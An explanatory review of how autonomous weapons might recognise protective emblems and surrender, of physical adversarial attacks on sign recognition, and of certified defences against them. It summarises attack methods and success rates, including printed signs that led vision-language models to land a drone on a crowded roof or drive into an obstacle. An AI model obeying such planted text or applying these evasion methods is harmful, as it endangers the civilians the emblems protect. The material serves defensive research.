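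The plan would require every manufacturer to fit tags and every existing portable weapon to be refitted. Hinck and colleagues admit that an army could use the tags to track enemy soldiers, but doubt that this would make soldiers much easier to find, since armies can already locate them in other ways. That seems too optimistic, because the other methods require an army to search, whereas a tag that every enemy weapon can read reveals where its carrier is.

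### Weapons that can only refuse

Galliott and Scholz (2018), in *Artificial Intelligence in Weapons*, propose a more modest "minimally-just" weapon, which follows people's targeting orders but aborts if it unexpectedly recognises a protected symbol, a protected site or a surrender. They contrast it with a "maximally-just" weapon, which would judge for itself whether an attack is permissible. Their example of a maximally-just weapon is the ethical governor, a prototype by the roboticist Ronald Arkin that checks proposed attacks against the laws of war and the rules of engagement.

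Their argument has four steps:

1. Conventional weapons already hit Red Cross buildings, religious sites and passenger trains by mistake, and some carry sensors that could help prevent this.
2. Recognising a short list of protected things takes much less judgement than deciding whether expected civilian deaths are proportionate to a military gain. Engineers can therefore start with existing technology.
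3. A device that can only block an attack cannot choose a victim. People still select the target through the normal process, which keeps the risks under control.
4. States are therefore morally obliged to develop such weapons, while maximally-just weapons are at most an optional extra. The legal review that Additional Protocol I requires for new weapons could make the safeguard a recommended standard.

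The first step is convincing. After Kunduz, the United States began loading its no-strike list into aircraft systems, a simple form of the same idea.

The second step depends on what the weapon has to recognise. *Criticizing Ethics According to Artificial Intelligence* (2024) objects to Arkin's governor because a machine must classify people correctly before any ethical rule can help, and even humans struggle to do this when fighters wear no uniform. This objection is weaker for a weapon that looks for a large red cross in daylight, but it applies fully to one that looks for surrender. Galliott and Scholz concede that some of their constraints are harder to implement than others.

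The third step is only partly right. A veto cannot start an attack, but it can still lead to deaths if troops under fire are relying on the strike it stops. A missile that aborts could also cause harm where it comes down. And commanders might check targets less carefully if they expect the weapon to catch their mistakes, much as Patriot crews came to rely on their computer's labels.

Galliott and Scholz respond to several ways of abusing the safeguard. They argue that if an enemy damages the weapon's sensor in self-defence, the target is not behaving like a humanitarian site and did not need the safeguard. If fighters display a false red cross, planners can use surveillance to look for it and ask the Red Cross whether the site is genuine. The weapon also keeps a log for later review.

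Their main answer is that the weapon reacts only to a protected sign that the planners did not expect. If the planners know about a cross and have concluded that it is false, the strike goes ahead. This limits the benefit of a false emblem that has been on display for some time, but not of one that appears just before the strike. It also removes the safeguard from a real hospital that the planners have mistaken for a disguised command post.

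Galliott and Scholz cite an experiment in which stop signs altered to deceive software failed to fool object detectors, though later experiments have fooled them. They want the code and training images to be public so that researchers everywhere can find weaknesses. Attackers could study the same material, but they would eventually get it even if it were kept secret, and open testing would at least give defenders a chance to fix faults first.

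They conclude that the moral case remains "undiminished" by countermeasures. This is too strong, because although abuse does not destroy the case for a veto, each successful deception makes an army less willing to keep it. There appears to be no published reply that addresses their paper by name. *Developing a Trusted Human-AI Network for Humanitarian Benefit* (2021) takes up the idea as "protective AI" and repeats the view that maximally-just machines may fall short of the human judgement the law requires.

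### Surrender as an intention

In *Twenty Seconds to Comply*, the philosopher Sparrow (2015) grants for the sake of argument that autonomous weapons can often distinguish military targets from civilian ones, but argues that surrender would still be very hard for them to recognise. A weapon that can identify an enemy soldier must also detect that the soldier has dropped his rifle, left cover and raised his hands. Such signs vary by country and type of unit, so the weapon has to recognise what the soldier means by them.

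According to Sparrow, a person who surrenders has three intentions:

- to stop fighting and submit to the enemy's control;
- to make the enemy aware of this;
- to make it so clear that an enemy who overlooks it would be negligent or unreasonable.

The third intention matters because surrender works somewhat like a promise. If the person intends to stop fighting, giving the signal is itself the surrender, and it immediately turns a lawful target into a protected person.

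Feigned surrender makes the task harder. If a weapon accepted every signal, troops could pretend to surrender whenever it approached and resume fighting when it left. Even if the machine recognised the trick once, it would have to judge whether the same unit was sincere the next time. Humans have evolved to read one another's intentions, and Sparrow thought in 2015 that machines might need decades to match them. AI has advanced greatly since, so his timetable deserves less weight than his analysis of the task.

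However, a weapon may not always have to infer intentions. Under Article 41, a clear expression of surrender is enough as long as the person neither fights nor flees. A machine could spare anyone who gives a recognised sign until that person does something hostile. It would need to recognise expressions and actions, but not sincerity. It would also spare many impostors, which its owner would have to accept. Sparrow's argument is therefore stronger against a weapon meant to reject false surrenders than against one that accepts any recognised sign. Unusual or unclear signs would remain a problem for both.

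A further complication is that most machines cannot take prisoners. Sparrow notes that soldiers could sincerely surrender to a drone, wait a reasonable time for somebody to collect them, and then lawfully rejoin the fighting. The other side might come to regard all surrenders to machines as tricks, which he calls disastrous.

Writers also disagree about how reliable the machine must be. Sparrow sets out three possible standards: the actual record of human soldiers, who are sometimes negligent; the performance of soldiers who make every reasonable effort; and near perfection. A machine could meet the first and still fail to give surrendering soldiers the care they are owed. *Reliability Standards for (Autonomous) Weapons* argues that the common objection to such weapons, that they are too unreliable, wrongly treats reliability as simple and easy to measure. A machine's success rate at recognising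 soldiers with raised hands in an open field would be a poor guide to how well it recognises wounded men in a dark trench.

### Surrender signals and their weaknesses

Some forms of surrender are easier for a machine to detect than others. All of those that Sparrow discusses can be feigned.

| Signal | What the machine must detect | How it can deceive |
|---|---|---|
| A soldier drops his weapon and raises his hands | A sequence of human actions | He picks the weapon up again later |
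| A tank crew turns the turret backwards, opens the hatches and climbs out | The turret, the hatches and the crew's position | The crew returns to the tank |
| A submarine surfaces with a white flag and its crew on deck | The vessel, the flag and the people | It dives and resumes the fight |
| A warship shows surrender flags or lights | Standard visual signals | The crew uses them to gain time |
| A unit switches on a surrender beacon | An agreed radio message | The unit keeps fighting or resumes later |

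The beacon is the only one of these signals that a digital signature could protect. A signature could show which unit's beacon sent the message and when, which would help hold that unit responsible if it then opened fire. It could not show that the unit meant to stop fighting. Sparrow points out that a feigned surrender might go unpunished if the weapon neither records nor transmits its sensor data.

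Sparrow considers surrender beacons plausible for aircraft, ships and armoured vehicles, but not for every infantry soldier, and "wildly implausible" for insurgents. Beacons would solve the recognition problem only if armies agreed that a unit remained a lawful target until it switched its beacon on. A soldier whose beacon was broken or lost could then be attacked while standing in the open with his hands up. Under the RFID plan, by contrast, a missing signal means protection. If armies continued to accept the traditional signs of surrender, beacons could help some people surrender without preventing others from doing so, but the weapon would still have to recognise raised hands.

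Requiring a person to approve each attack would leave the decision to someone better able to judge. Sparrow objects that this fails when communications are down or events move too fast, which are the conditions for which armies want autonomous weapons. Attacking only units that are firing would also avoid most mistakes, but enemy troops would soon learn to stop firing when the weapon was near. Sparrow prefers to confine autonomous weapons to settings where surrender is rare or easy to recognise, such as air combat, where there is no widely agreed way for an aircraft to surrender.

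A target might also surrender after a weapon is fired, since a heavy torpedo can run for about 40 minutes. Sparrow would not blame a commander who had checked the target before firing. A machine that hunts for months over a wide area is different, because nobody has checked whether the particular crew it attacks has surrendered. He leaves open whether such use could be ethical if the risk were low enough.

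### No public tests and no settled rules

No public test from 2025 or 2026 appears to show how reliably a military system recognises protective emblems or surrender. Just Security's *A Feasible Precaution Ignored*, from April 2026, reports that the Pentagon does not specifically require targeting software to recognise humanitarian workers and has no clear standard for measuring whether it does. It also says that protective emblems seem to be missing from training data or treated as background. That claim is an inference about largely secret systems, but without a test requirement, such a gap would be easy to overlook.

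Just Security proposes pass-or-fail tests in which software must not recommend a strike when a protective emblem is present. It also calls for commanders to confirm before deployment that a system has been checked against the humanitarian groups working in the area, and for the ICRC to set up a working group on training data and standards. It considers the plans for a next-generation emblem too demanding to spread quickly, so it recommends starting with existing emblems.

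This is a sensible order, provided the tests use realistic sensors and conditions. Software could pass a test on daylight photographs and still miss a marking at night, as the drone operator missed the World Central Kitchen logos. Those logos were not protective emblems, so a test limited to red crosses, crescents and crystals would not have covered them. The tests would also need to include buildings without emblems, because software that never recommended a strike would otherwise pass.

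States have not agreed on binding rules specific to autonomous weapons. In December 2024 the UN General Assembly voted 166 to 3, with 15 abstentions, to continue talks. American policy does not ban such weapons but requires a legal review of them and appropriate human judgement over the use of force. *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (2025) argues that critics misunderstand the duty to distinguish fighters from civilians, define autonomous weapons too broadly and overlook how armies develop and use them.

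Since 2021, the ICRC has recommended that states prohibit autonomous weapons that target people or have effects nobody can sufficiently predict, and restrict the rest. Its *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) says that armed forces already use autonomous weapons against missiles, radars and warships, generally where there are no civilians and often under human supervision. It warns that looser limits on where these weapons are used and what they target, together with swarms and AI in targeting, could erode existing restraints.

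A ban on targeting people would remove the need for machines to interpret a soldier's raised hands before attacking him. Surrender would still be a problem, because a weapon aimed at a tank or warship can kill crew members who have already surrendered.

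## Adversarial examples against sign recognition

No public test shows how reliably military software recognises a red cross, but researchers have spent almost a decade testing how machines read traffic signs. *A Cross-Frequency Protective Emblem* cites traffic-sign recognition as an example of how a weapon could learn to recognise a red cross. Traffic signs and the red cross both have an officially prescribed design that a camera can read, and neither carries a signature. Experiments with altered stop signs are therefore the best public evidence of what an adversary could do to software that detects emblems.

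### Stickers on a stop sign

Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017) made the subject famous with an experiment in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*. They altered stop signs so that software would classify them as speed limit signs. Some alterations were posters covering the whole sign, and others were stickers that a passer-by might ignore because they resembled graffiti or abstract art.

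The team built two image classifiers, one for 17 common American signs and one for German signs with American stop signs added. They correctly classified 91 and 95.7 per cent of ordinary test pictures, respectively. The team had full access to both models when designing the alterations. It then photographed the signs from up to 12 metres away and at angles of up to 60 degrees, and filmed them from a car approaching at up to 20 miles per hour. An image of an altered sign counted as a success only if the classifier gave the wrong answer the team had chosen and had correctly classified an unaltered sign under the same conditions.

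| Alteration | Classifier | Success in still photographs | Success in frames from the car |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poster | American signs | 100% | 100% |
| Graffiti-like stickers | American signs | 66.7% | Not reported |
| Abstract stickers | American signs | 100% | 84.8% |
| Abstract stickers | German signs | 80% | 87.5% |

The researchers cropped every image by hand so that the sign filled the picture, whereas a car has to find the sign first. When they cropped less carefully, the abstract stickers' average success rate fell to 70 per cent on the American classifier and 60 per cent on the German one. *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* (2017), for which Eykholt's group shared its data, reported that such attacks did not fool object detectors, which locate a sign as well as label it. But Eykholt and colleagues soon fooled a detector with an improved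 version of their method. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) reported the first successful physical attack on the sign recognition of a commercial car.

### Four cars on a parking roof

Deceiving one car is weak evidence about cars in general. In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, a study for the 2025 NDSS security conference, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) tried to make four recent car models from popular brands in the United States miss stop signs and 25-mile-per-hour signs.

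They had no access to the cars' software, so they designed the alterations on public detectors and tested whether the effect would *transfer*, meaning it would also work on a model the designer has never seen. They rebuilt three published attacks, including Eykholt's, and designed each on two detectors. With the signs each car could recognise, this made 30 combinations, and they ran each three times.

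Twenty-eight of the 30 combinations had no effect. The other two made the same car miss the stop sign in all three runs, although that car still read the altered speed limit signs correctly. The overall success rate was 6.7 per cent, whereas the transfer rates in the original papers averaged 51.6 per cent. Those laboratory rates were also a poor guide to which attacks would work. The attack with the highest published rate, 89.8 per cent, failed on all four cars, even though its inventors had reported fooling a commercial car. Eykholt's method produced one of the two successes despite having the lowest published rate, 18.9 per cent.

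Wang and colleagues drove at 5 miles per hour on sunny afternoons, so the results may not hold at normal speeds or at night. They estimate that their findings apply to at least a third of the sign-recognition systems sold in the United States in 2023. This estimate is generous because they counted all sales of five brands but tested only one model each from four of those brands.

### Why the cars' memory matters

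The researchers showed a sign to a stationary car for one to three seconds, took it away, waited for up to a minute and drove the car past the empty spot. Three of the four cars had stored the sign and responded as if it were still there.

To hide a sign from such a car, an attack has to work at every moment when the car could register the sign. To make the car see a false sign, it has to work only once. Suppose there are $m$ such moments during the approach and the attack succeeds at each with probability $x$, independently of the others. Then

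$$P(\text{sign hidden}) = x^m, \qquad P(\text{false sign accepted}) = 1-(1-x)^m.$$

With $x = 0.5$ and $m = 5$, the attacker hides a real sign 3 per cent of the time and gets a false one accepted 97 per cent of the time. The usual measure, the attack's average success rate over video frames, would be 50 per cent in both cases.

Wang and colleagues applied this reasoning to printed signs filmed outdoors and run through research detectors. Eykholt's method hid the sign in 57 per cent of frames on average, but the estimated chance of hiding it for the whole approach to it was under 7 per cent. Another attack had two versions, one to hide a sign and one to create a false one. On detectors it was not designed for, their estimated chances of success were 12 per cent and 64 per cent respectively.

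Those estimates depend on treating the moments as independent, but an attack that works in one frame will often work in the next. The team also never showed the false signs to the cars. Memory cannot fully explain why attacks failed on the parking roof, because the one car without it resisted all six versions of the attacks, and both successes were against a car that had it.

### Newer attacks on signs

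Standard classifiers are still easy to mislead at close range. *Distilling Vision-Language Models for Robust Traffic Sign Perception in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) tested Eykholt's method on a real speed limit sign, photographed from four distances between 0.8 and 4.6 metres. Four common models read the sign correctly in 6 of 16 cases, and in 12 of 16 with the paper's proposed defence.

Kühr, Yildirim and colleagues (2026), in *The Spectrum Strikes Back*, attacked sign recognition with near-infrared light, which many cameras detect but people cannot see. They report high success rates with two signs and 12 models at distances of up to 20 metres, without access to the models' internal workings. An attacker could also switch the light on only for one chosen vehicle.

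The attack works only at dawn or at night, and only on cameras without a filter that blocks infrared light. Kühr and colleagues recommend such a filter as a defence, which is reasonable for a car that can manage without infrared. But the filter would stop a drone that relies on near-infrared light from seeing in the dark.

### Written signs that misdirect machines

A vision-language model takes images and text as input and produces text. Developers have begun using these models to steer robots and drones because they can reason about situations they weren't trained on. They can also read text in images, so an attacker may be able to mislead them with a written instruction that passersby could read too.

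Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025), in *CHAI*, tested misleading signs on simulated and real machines. In one task, a drone had to choose between an empty roof and a crowded one for an emergency landing. With a misleading sign on the crowded roof, GPT-4o chose that roof in 73 per cent of the images. In another task, a small robot car faced an obstacle and should have stopped. GPT-4o issued the command to drive on in 88 to 93 per cent of cases with a printed sign in view, compared with 4 per cent without it. InternVL, a smaller open model, did so in 42 to 54 per cent of cases with the sign and 17 per cent without.

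In one answer, GPT-4o identified the risk of a collision but then treated the sign as evidence that the way was clear. Burbano and colleagues assumed that the attacker knew the machine's task and instructions and could test signs on the model beforehand, which are strong assumptions for a military system.

In *Physical Prompt Injection Attacks on Large Vision–Language Models*, Ling, Hu and colleagues (2026) assumed an attacker who does not know what the user has asked and cannot query the machine. Printed text still misdirected a camera vehicle in 80 to 98 per cent of tests, depending on which of six models controlled it. However, they counted a test as a success if a chosen word appeared in the answer, and a model could use the word without obeying the sign.

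Success rates were 81 to 99 per cent at one metre but only 5 to 36 per cent at five metres. At a viewing angle of 60 degrees they were 3 to 31 per cent, which does not fit Ling and colleagues' claim that the attack is highly robust to changes of viewpoint. Volunteers also found the text hard to read at five metres, which suggests that the models failed to read the sign rather than read it and rejected it.

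*Reading Between the Pixels* (2026) points out that models differ widely in how easily text misleads them. *Not What You Asked For* (2026), a study of household robots, cites a benchmark in which misleading text lowered the accuracy of 99 models by an average of 26 per cent.

Telling a model to ignore all writing would stop these attacks, but it would also make the model ignore real warnings. Chang, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *If you're waiting for a sign... that might not be it!*, give the example of a sign telling a car to turn right, which may direct it around a roadblock or over a cliff. Nothing in the picture establishes who put the sign up. They tested seven models, mostly with text added to digital images. Without a defence, GPT-5 followed 4 per cent of the helpful instructions and none of the misleading ones, while GPT-4o followed 65 per cent of the helpful ones and 8 per cent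 of the misleading ones. Claude 3.5 Sonnet followed misleading instructions more often than helpful ones, at 12 per cent and 9 per cent.

Chang and colleagues then added a separate step in which a model judges whether an instruction makes sense in its setting. With this step, six of the seven systems followed at least 90 per cent of the helpful instructions and at most 3.3 per cent of the misleading ones. This is a large improvement, but the step assesses plausibility and cannot establish where a sign came from, so a false red cross on a building that looks like a clinic could pass.

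### How fragile are the attacks?

A physical attack has to survive changes in distance, angle and light, and usually has to work on a model the attacker has never seen. There is plenty of evidence that this is difficult. Text stops working when the camera is too far away, and the infrared attack stops working in daylight. An attack can also work less well at close range. When Wang and colleagues tested Eykholt's method on a detector they had full access to, the method hid the stop sign in nearly every frame beyond 20 metres, but in only 10 per cent of frames between 5 and 10 metres.

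Making an attack transfer to another model is even harder. By adding faint noise to the image, Chang and colleagues could control a model they had full access to in up to 98 per cent of tests, but the same noise worked on two other models at most 14 per cent of the time. Even when an attack fools a detector, it may not affect the vehicle. *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (2026) cites earlier work in which attacks that made a detector miss over 70 per cent of objects had no effect once the tests included the car's tracking, planning and control. *AdROD* (2026) notes that a car will probably break a traffic rule only if detection fails over several frames. In its outdoor test, a printed patch on a stop sign did not begin to fool an ordinary detector until the 126th video frame.

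The sceptics are therefore right that nobody has shown a way to make stop signs disappear for cars in general. This is less reassuring for weapons, because the two attacks that worked on a commercial car did so every time, and if an army buys thousands of identical drones, they all share the same weaknesses. An enemy can also capture a drone and study its software, as it could capture an IFF set, and then it doesn't need to rely on transfer.

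Written signs also depend less on the quirks of one model, because any model that can read may respond to them. Chang and colleagues found that as models perceive a scene better, they respond more to both helpful and misleading signs. The newest evidence therefore supports the sceptics more on altered patterns than on misleading text. However, most of the vision-language models tested here have successors, so the exact rates may already be out of date.

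### From stop signs to red crosses

The kind of detector that recognises traffic signs can also recognise emblems. *Developing a Trusted Human-AI Network for Humanitarian Benefit* shows a standard one, Faster R-CNN, marking red crosses on the tents and trucks of a mobile military hospital. Wang and colleagues designed half of their attacks using a detector from the same family, and one of those attacks fooled a commercial car. Emblem detectors are probably vulnerable too, but the humanitarian paper gives no error rate for its detector and reports no attempt to deceive it.

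The success rates for traffic signs do not carry over to emblems, because none of the sign experiments reproduced the conditions in which emblems are seen. A traffic sign has a standard size, faces the road and comes within a few metres of the camera. An emblem may be a small flag or cover a whole roof, and a drone may see it from above, from hundreds of metres away, or through an infrared sensor that does not register its colours.

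A drone may also watch for much longer than a car does, as the gunship crew did at Kunduz. If a drone remembered every glimpse of an emblem during an hour of observation, an adversary would find it very hard to hide a real emblem and fairly easy to get a false one accepted. The law requires an attacker to presume protection in case of doubt, which also favours accepting a false emblem over missing a real one, but fighters would benefit from that error too.

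Motives also differ. A vandal may want a car to miss a stop sign, but few people in a war gain from making a weapon fail to detect a real red cross. The hospital wants the emblem to be detected, and an army that intends to hit the hospital does not need to fool its own recognition system. Fighters, however, have an obvious reason to display something that the weapon will misidentify as an emblem.

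### The risks that remain

Software that looks for protected people and objects can fail in three ways, and the public evidence for each is uneven.

| Risk | What researchers have measured | What remains an inference |
|---|---|---|
| The software misses a genuine emblem | Altered traffic signs, on research models and four commercial cars | How often an attack would hide a red cross from a drone |
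| The software takes something else for an emblem | False stop signs on research detectors, and false police markings in images | Whether a weapon would spare the target |
| The software misclassifies people or objects without an emblem | Altered household objects and a scale-model vehicle | How often an attack would make civilians look like fighters |

Of the possible failures, missing a genuine emblem has the best evidence, although all of it comes from traffic signs. Ordinary causes of this failure are probably more common than deliberate attacks. *Developing a Trusted Human-AI Network for Humanitarian Benefit* describes strikes by the Saudi-led coalition in Yemen on hospitals that displayed a red crescent and had reported their location. The coalition mistook them for military targets, although nobody had tampered with the emblem. As at Kunduz, a digitally signed broadcast might have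 helped if the forces carrying out the strikes could receive it.

*CHAI* describes a close parallel to accepting a false emblem. A drone system had to find a police car from a particular town, and in one example it rejected a plain civilian car until the researchers added police lettering to the image. Such lettering misled GPT-4o 91 per cent of the time on a set of previously unseen images. A person might have made the same mistake, so this is more like painting a red cross on an ammunition lorry than a trick that works only on software. A pattern that software classifies as an emblem but people do not would be harder to expose, because a photograph of it would not look like misuse. Researchers have used such patterns to make detectors detect false stop signs, but whether this would work with protective emblems is unknown.

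Signatures only partly solve this problem. A weapon must also respect painted crosses, which have no signature, so a false painted cross would still deceive it.

The evidence is thinnest on misclassifying people and objects without an emblem, although most of the people the law protects carry none. Eykholt and colleagues made a classifier label a microwave oven as a phone in 90 per cent of test photographs and a coffee mug as a cash machine in 71 per cent. In *Towards Universal Physical Adversarial Attacks* (2026), adversarial camouflage on a 1:18 scale model of a vehicle defeated recognition in 66 to 73 per cent of physical tests, depending on the type of recognition model, which was less than in simulation. Neither study tested whether a civilian could be made to look like a fighter.

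People fail to recognize civilians even without any adversarial pattern. *Developing a Trusted Human-AI Network for Humanitarian Benefit* cites an analysis of more than 2,000 incidents in which military operations harmed civilians. Human error caused the vast majority, with attackers either missing signs that civilians were present or mistaking civilians for combatants. The analysis shows that the problem is common, but it doesn't measure how often software would make the same errors or how much an adversary could increase their frequency.

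### Why a signature cannot correct the classifier

A digital signature can authenticate only a message that the system receives. A farmer carrying a shovel sends no message, so the model has to decide from the image whether the shovel is a rifle. If the enemy jams a hospital's signed broadcast, the model likewise has to identify the hospital from the image.

Suppose that an area contains $N$ protected people and objects, that valid signals from a share $a$ of them reach the weapon, and that the model mistakes a share $e$ of the others for military targets. If the weapon spares everyone with a valid signal, the number it wrongly treats as targets is

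$$N(1-a)e.$$

If 200 of 1,000 protected people and objects send signals and the model has an error rate of 2 per cent on the other 800, the weapon misidentifies 16. Making the signatures harder to forge does not change that number. If an adversary raises the error rate to 10 per cent, the weapon misidentifies 80, or 100 if the adversary also jams every signal. More transmitters would increase $a$, but they cannot cover every civilian in a war. Reducing the error rate $e$ requires better recognition, other sensors or certified defences, which come with a proof that certain changes to an image cannot alter the model's output.

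## Certified defences and multiple sensors: what they guarantee

Researchers have worked on defences against adversarial examples for more than a decade, and other researchers have kept breaking them. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) reports that one team evaded ten methods for detecting adversarial images, another got around seven of the nine defences accepted at ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, in 2018, and a third broke thirteen defences published between 2018 and 2020.

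### Why good test results did not last

A defence can do well against existing attacks and still fail against an *adaptive attack*, one designed with full knowledge of that defence. The seven defences from 2018 all obscured the gradient, a calculation of how much each pixel affects the model's answer. Standard attack software relies on the gradient, so it failed and the defences looked strong. The models still made mistakes that an attacker could find by other methods.

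Defences against *adversarial patches*, which are adversarial examples confined to one region of the scene, such as a sticker, have the same problem. *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (Zheng, Sun and colleagues, 2025) compared 11 such defences and found that adaptive attacks could substantially bypass existing ones. PAD, which finds patches and erases them, held up fairly well. But it needs about 30 seconds per image, and in photographs of printed patches it tended to mistake people for patches. A weapon that used PAD could therefore erase civilians from the images it relies on to detect them.

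A *certified defence* comes with a proof that no attack within a stated limit will succeed on a given image, even a new attack by someone who knows everything about the software. A test shows only that the attacks tried did not work. The proof does not cover attacks beyond the limit, and it holds for only some images.

### Masking an image twice

Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal (2021), in *PatchCleanser*, introduced a certified defence that works with any image classifier. It blanks out parts of the image with square masks:

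1. Choose a set of masks so that any patch of the assumed size fits completely under at least one of them.
2. Classify the image under each mask in turn. If all the answers agree, return that answer.
3. If they disagree, take each answer that differs from the majority. Keep its mask in place and add every mask in turn as a second one. If all the new answers match the dissenting one, return it.
4. If no dissenting answer passes this check, return the majority answer.

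To find out whether an image is certified, the developers take the unattacked image $x$, whose correct label $y$ they know, and try every pair of masks, including the same mask twice. The image is certified if the classifier $f$ is right each time:

$$f(x \odot m_i \odot m_j) = y \quad \text{for all masks } m_i, m_j,$$

where $\odot$ means applying a mask.

Suppose a picture of an ambulance is ten columns wide and a patch is at most two columns wide. Three masks are enough to cover the patch wherever it is. Mask A hides columns 1 to 4, B hides 4 to 7 and C hides 7 to 10. The masks can be paired in six ways (AA, AB, AC, BB, BC and CC). If the classifier outputs "ambulance" for all six pairs, the picture is certified.

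An adversary puts a patch on columns 5 and 6. Mask B covers the whole patch, so the classifier receives the same input as it would without the attack and outputs "ambulance". Under masks A and C, the patch is visible and may change the output.

| Answers under A, B and C | Second round | Final answer |
|---|---|---|
| Lorry, ambulance, lorry | B with each mask gives "ambulance" every time, so it passes | Ambulance |
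| Ambulance, ambulance, lorry | C with B gives "ambulance", so "lorry" fails | Ambulance |
| Ambulance, ambulance, ambulance | Not needed | Ambulance |

The same reasoning works for any certified image, whatever the patch looks like, because one mask always removes the patch. That mask produces the right answer in the first round, so the first-round answers can't all agree on a wrong one. A wrong dissenting answer can't pass the second round, because adding that mask brings back the right answer. If the majority is wrong, the right answer is among the dissenters and passes the second round, so the procedure returns it instead of the majority answer.

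### Certified rates, 2021 to 2026

Xiang and colleagues tested PatchCleanser on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. They assumed an attacker could place one square patch, covering 2 per cent of the image, anywhere in it. Their best version labelled 83.9 per cent of unattacked images correctly and certified 62.1 per cent of all test images. The best earlier defence in their comparison had certified 26 per cent. Speed matters for a missile with two seconds left to turn away. With 36 masks, PatchCleanser took about two thirds of a second per image. A faster setting took 0.08 seconds but certified only 44.3 per cent of images.

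Those results have since been surpassed. The highest recent figure for the same patch size is 75.5 per cent, which Lyu, Lin and colleagues (2025) report in *CertMask* for a method with a single round of masking. This figure deserves some caution because their published proofs establish that enough masks cover the patch, but not that the rule for choosing among conflicting answers always picks the right one. The strongest comparable competing method they cite certifies 64.9 per cent, only slightly more than PatchCleanser did in 2021.

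ImageNet results are also a poor guide to emblems, because an object such as a dog is still recognisable when partly hidden. Saxena, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training*, applied PatchCleanser to German traffic signs and could certify only 1.7 to 4.8 per cent of them. A mask large enough to cover an adversarial patch could also hide the small symbol in the middle of the sign. Speed limit signs for 30, 50 and 80 look the same without their digits, and with one of the two ordinary models, PatchCleanser certified no speed limit signs. Training the classifier on masked signs raised the best certified rate to 60 per cent.

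The same difficulty is worse for a red cross on a vehicle. Saxena and colleagues say their training forces the model to rely on cues away from the centre of the sign, but an army's ambulance and its troop carrier may differ only in the cross, so there may be no such cues. If the emblem is smaller than the assumed patch, an adversary can cover it entirely, and then no algorithm can recover it from that picture.

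Certified defences for object detectors are less advanced. The two in the benchmark by Zheng and colleagues date from 2021 and 2023. Against one patch, they scored 69 to 71 out of 100 for average precision, a measure that penalises both missed people and false detections. Undefended detectors scored 32 and 44, and the best uncertified defences about 87. All of these scores were measured against a particular attack and are not guaranteed rates. *PatchDEMUX* (2025) extends PatchCleanser's masking to classifiers that give one image several labels. Such a classifier could label both a hospital tent and a military lorry in the same picture, but the labels would not show which one bears the emblem.

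### What the proof assumes

PatchCleanser's developers must decide the maximum patch size and the number of patches in advance. On a sample of ImageNet images, its certified rate was 63.2 per cent for one patch of 2 per cent and 45.8 per cent for two patches of 1 per cent each. For a patch half as wide as the image, the rate was 20.5 per cent.

The limit is a share of the picture, so the size of sheet it covers also depends on how much of the scene the camera shows. A sheet one metre square fills 0.25 per cent of a picture that shows 20 by 20 metres of roof. If the drone zooms in until the picture shows 5 by 5 metres, the sheet fills 4 per cent, and a guarantee that covers up to 2 per cent no longer applies.

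The proof also requires the classifier to label the unattacked image correctly, and to keep doing so under every pair of masks, so it doesn't protect an ambulance that the software would have mistaken for a lorry anyway. It covers only changes inside the patch, which excludes camouflage over a whole vehicle, fog, darkness and full-size false emblems. If someone paints a red cross on an ammunition lorry, a certified classifier that reports the cross is working correctly.

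Developers certify test images whose labels they know, but a drone in use has no correct label for the object in view. It could use the classifier's own answer instead, but Zhou, Wei and colleagues (2026) proved in *MRCert* that PatchCleanser and its successors can then never certify an attacked image if the patch has changed the classifier's original answer, even when the defence later corrects it. Their own method, which applies up to four masks, issued correct certificates for 24.8 per cent of such images with a patch covering about 2 per cent of the image, and for 35.1 per cent with a patch a quarter of that size. These certificates still assume at most one patch within the size limit.

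Suppose a drone's software meets 1,000 genuine emblems and does as well on them as the best model of Saxena and colleagues did on traffic signs. With no attack, it recognises 937. If an adversary attacks every emblem with a patch within the limit, the certified rate means that the software will still recognise at least 600. It might recognise many more. The equivalent figure was 857 in the attack that Saxena and colleagues tried, but they aimed that attack at the classifier without its defence, so an adaptive attacker could probably push the number lower, though not below 600.

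### Checking one sensor against another

Other sensors can check a camera's output. Lidar maps an object's shape by timing laser pulses, radar measures distance and speed in the dark, and a thermal camera records heat. A sticker that causes an ambulance to be classified as a tank in camera images doesn't change the vehicle's shape or the heat of its engine. If an adversary could fool each of three sensors one time in ten, and the failures were independent, all three would fail together once in 1,000 attempts.

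Multiple sensors may not be independent, because a single object can affect several at once. In *Invisible for both Camera and LiDAR* (2021), Cao, Wang and colleagues designed objects to evade driving software that combined a camera with lidar, and the software failed to detect them in over 90 per cent of tests. A 3D-printed version also evaded detection in tests with real sensors, and in simulation the car hit the object every time.

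Combining sensors can still help. Hallyburton, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Security Analysis of Camera-LiDAR Fusion Against Black-Box Attacks on Autonomous Vehicles*, found that known lidar spoofing attacks that had deceived lidar-only systems could not disrupt systems that also used a camera. They then designed an attack that kept the two sensors' data consistent, and all eight systems they tested were vulnerable to it. Many single-sensor defences had also failed against attacks adapted to them.

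Extra sensors have a more basic limitation with emblems, because a painted cross has no depth for lidar or radar to measure, and a thermal camera may miss it too. These sensors can confirm that the object in the camera image is an armoured vehicle, but usually not that it is an ambulance.

### Stopping when the evidence conflicts

A system can also give no answer when its sensors or its results from masked images disagree, and either stop or ask a person. This makes it less likely to strike something protected by mistake. It also makes a guarantee easier to obtain, because the software only has to detect that something may be wrong.

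*Toward Patch Robustness Certification and Detection for Deep Learning Systems* (Zhou, Wei and colleagues, 2025) describes HiCert, a system that guarantees a warning if a patch leads to a wrong label. In tests on ImageNet with a patch covering about 2 per cent of the image, HiCert labelled the original image correctly and provided this guarantee for 82 per cent of images, compared with 69.3 per cent for a standard warning method. When there was no warning, 97.5 per cent of HiCert's labels were correct, compared with 91.3 per cent for the standard method.

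But HiCert gave false alerts on 48.6 per cent of the unattacked images that the classifier had labelled correctly, up from 16 per cent. Including mislabelled images, about 566 of every 1,000 unattacked images triggered a warning, compared with 241 under the standard method. If a person needed one minute to check each warning, every 1,000 images would take more than nine hours to review instead of four.

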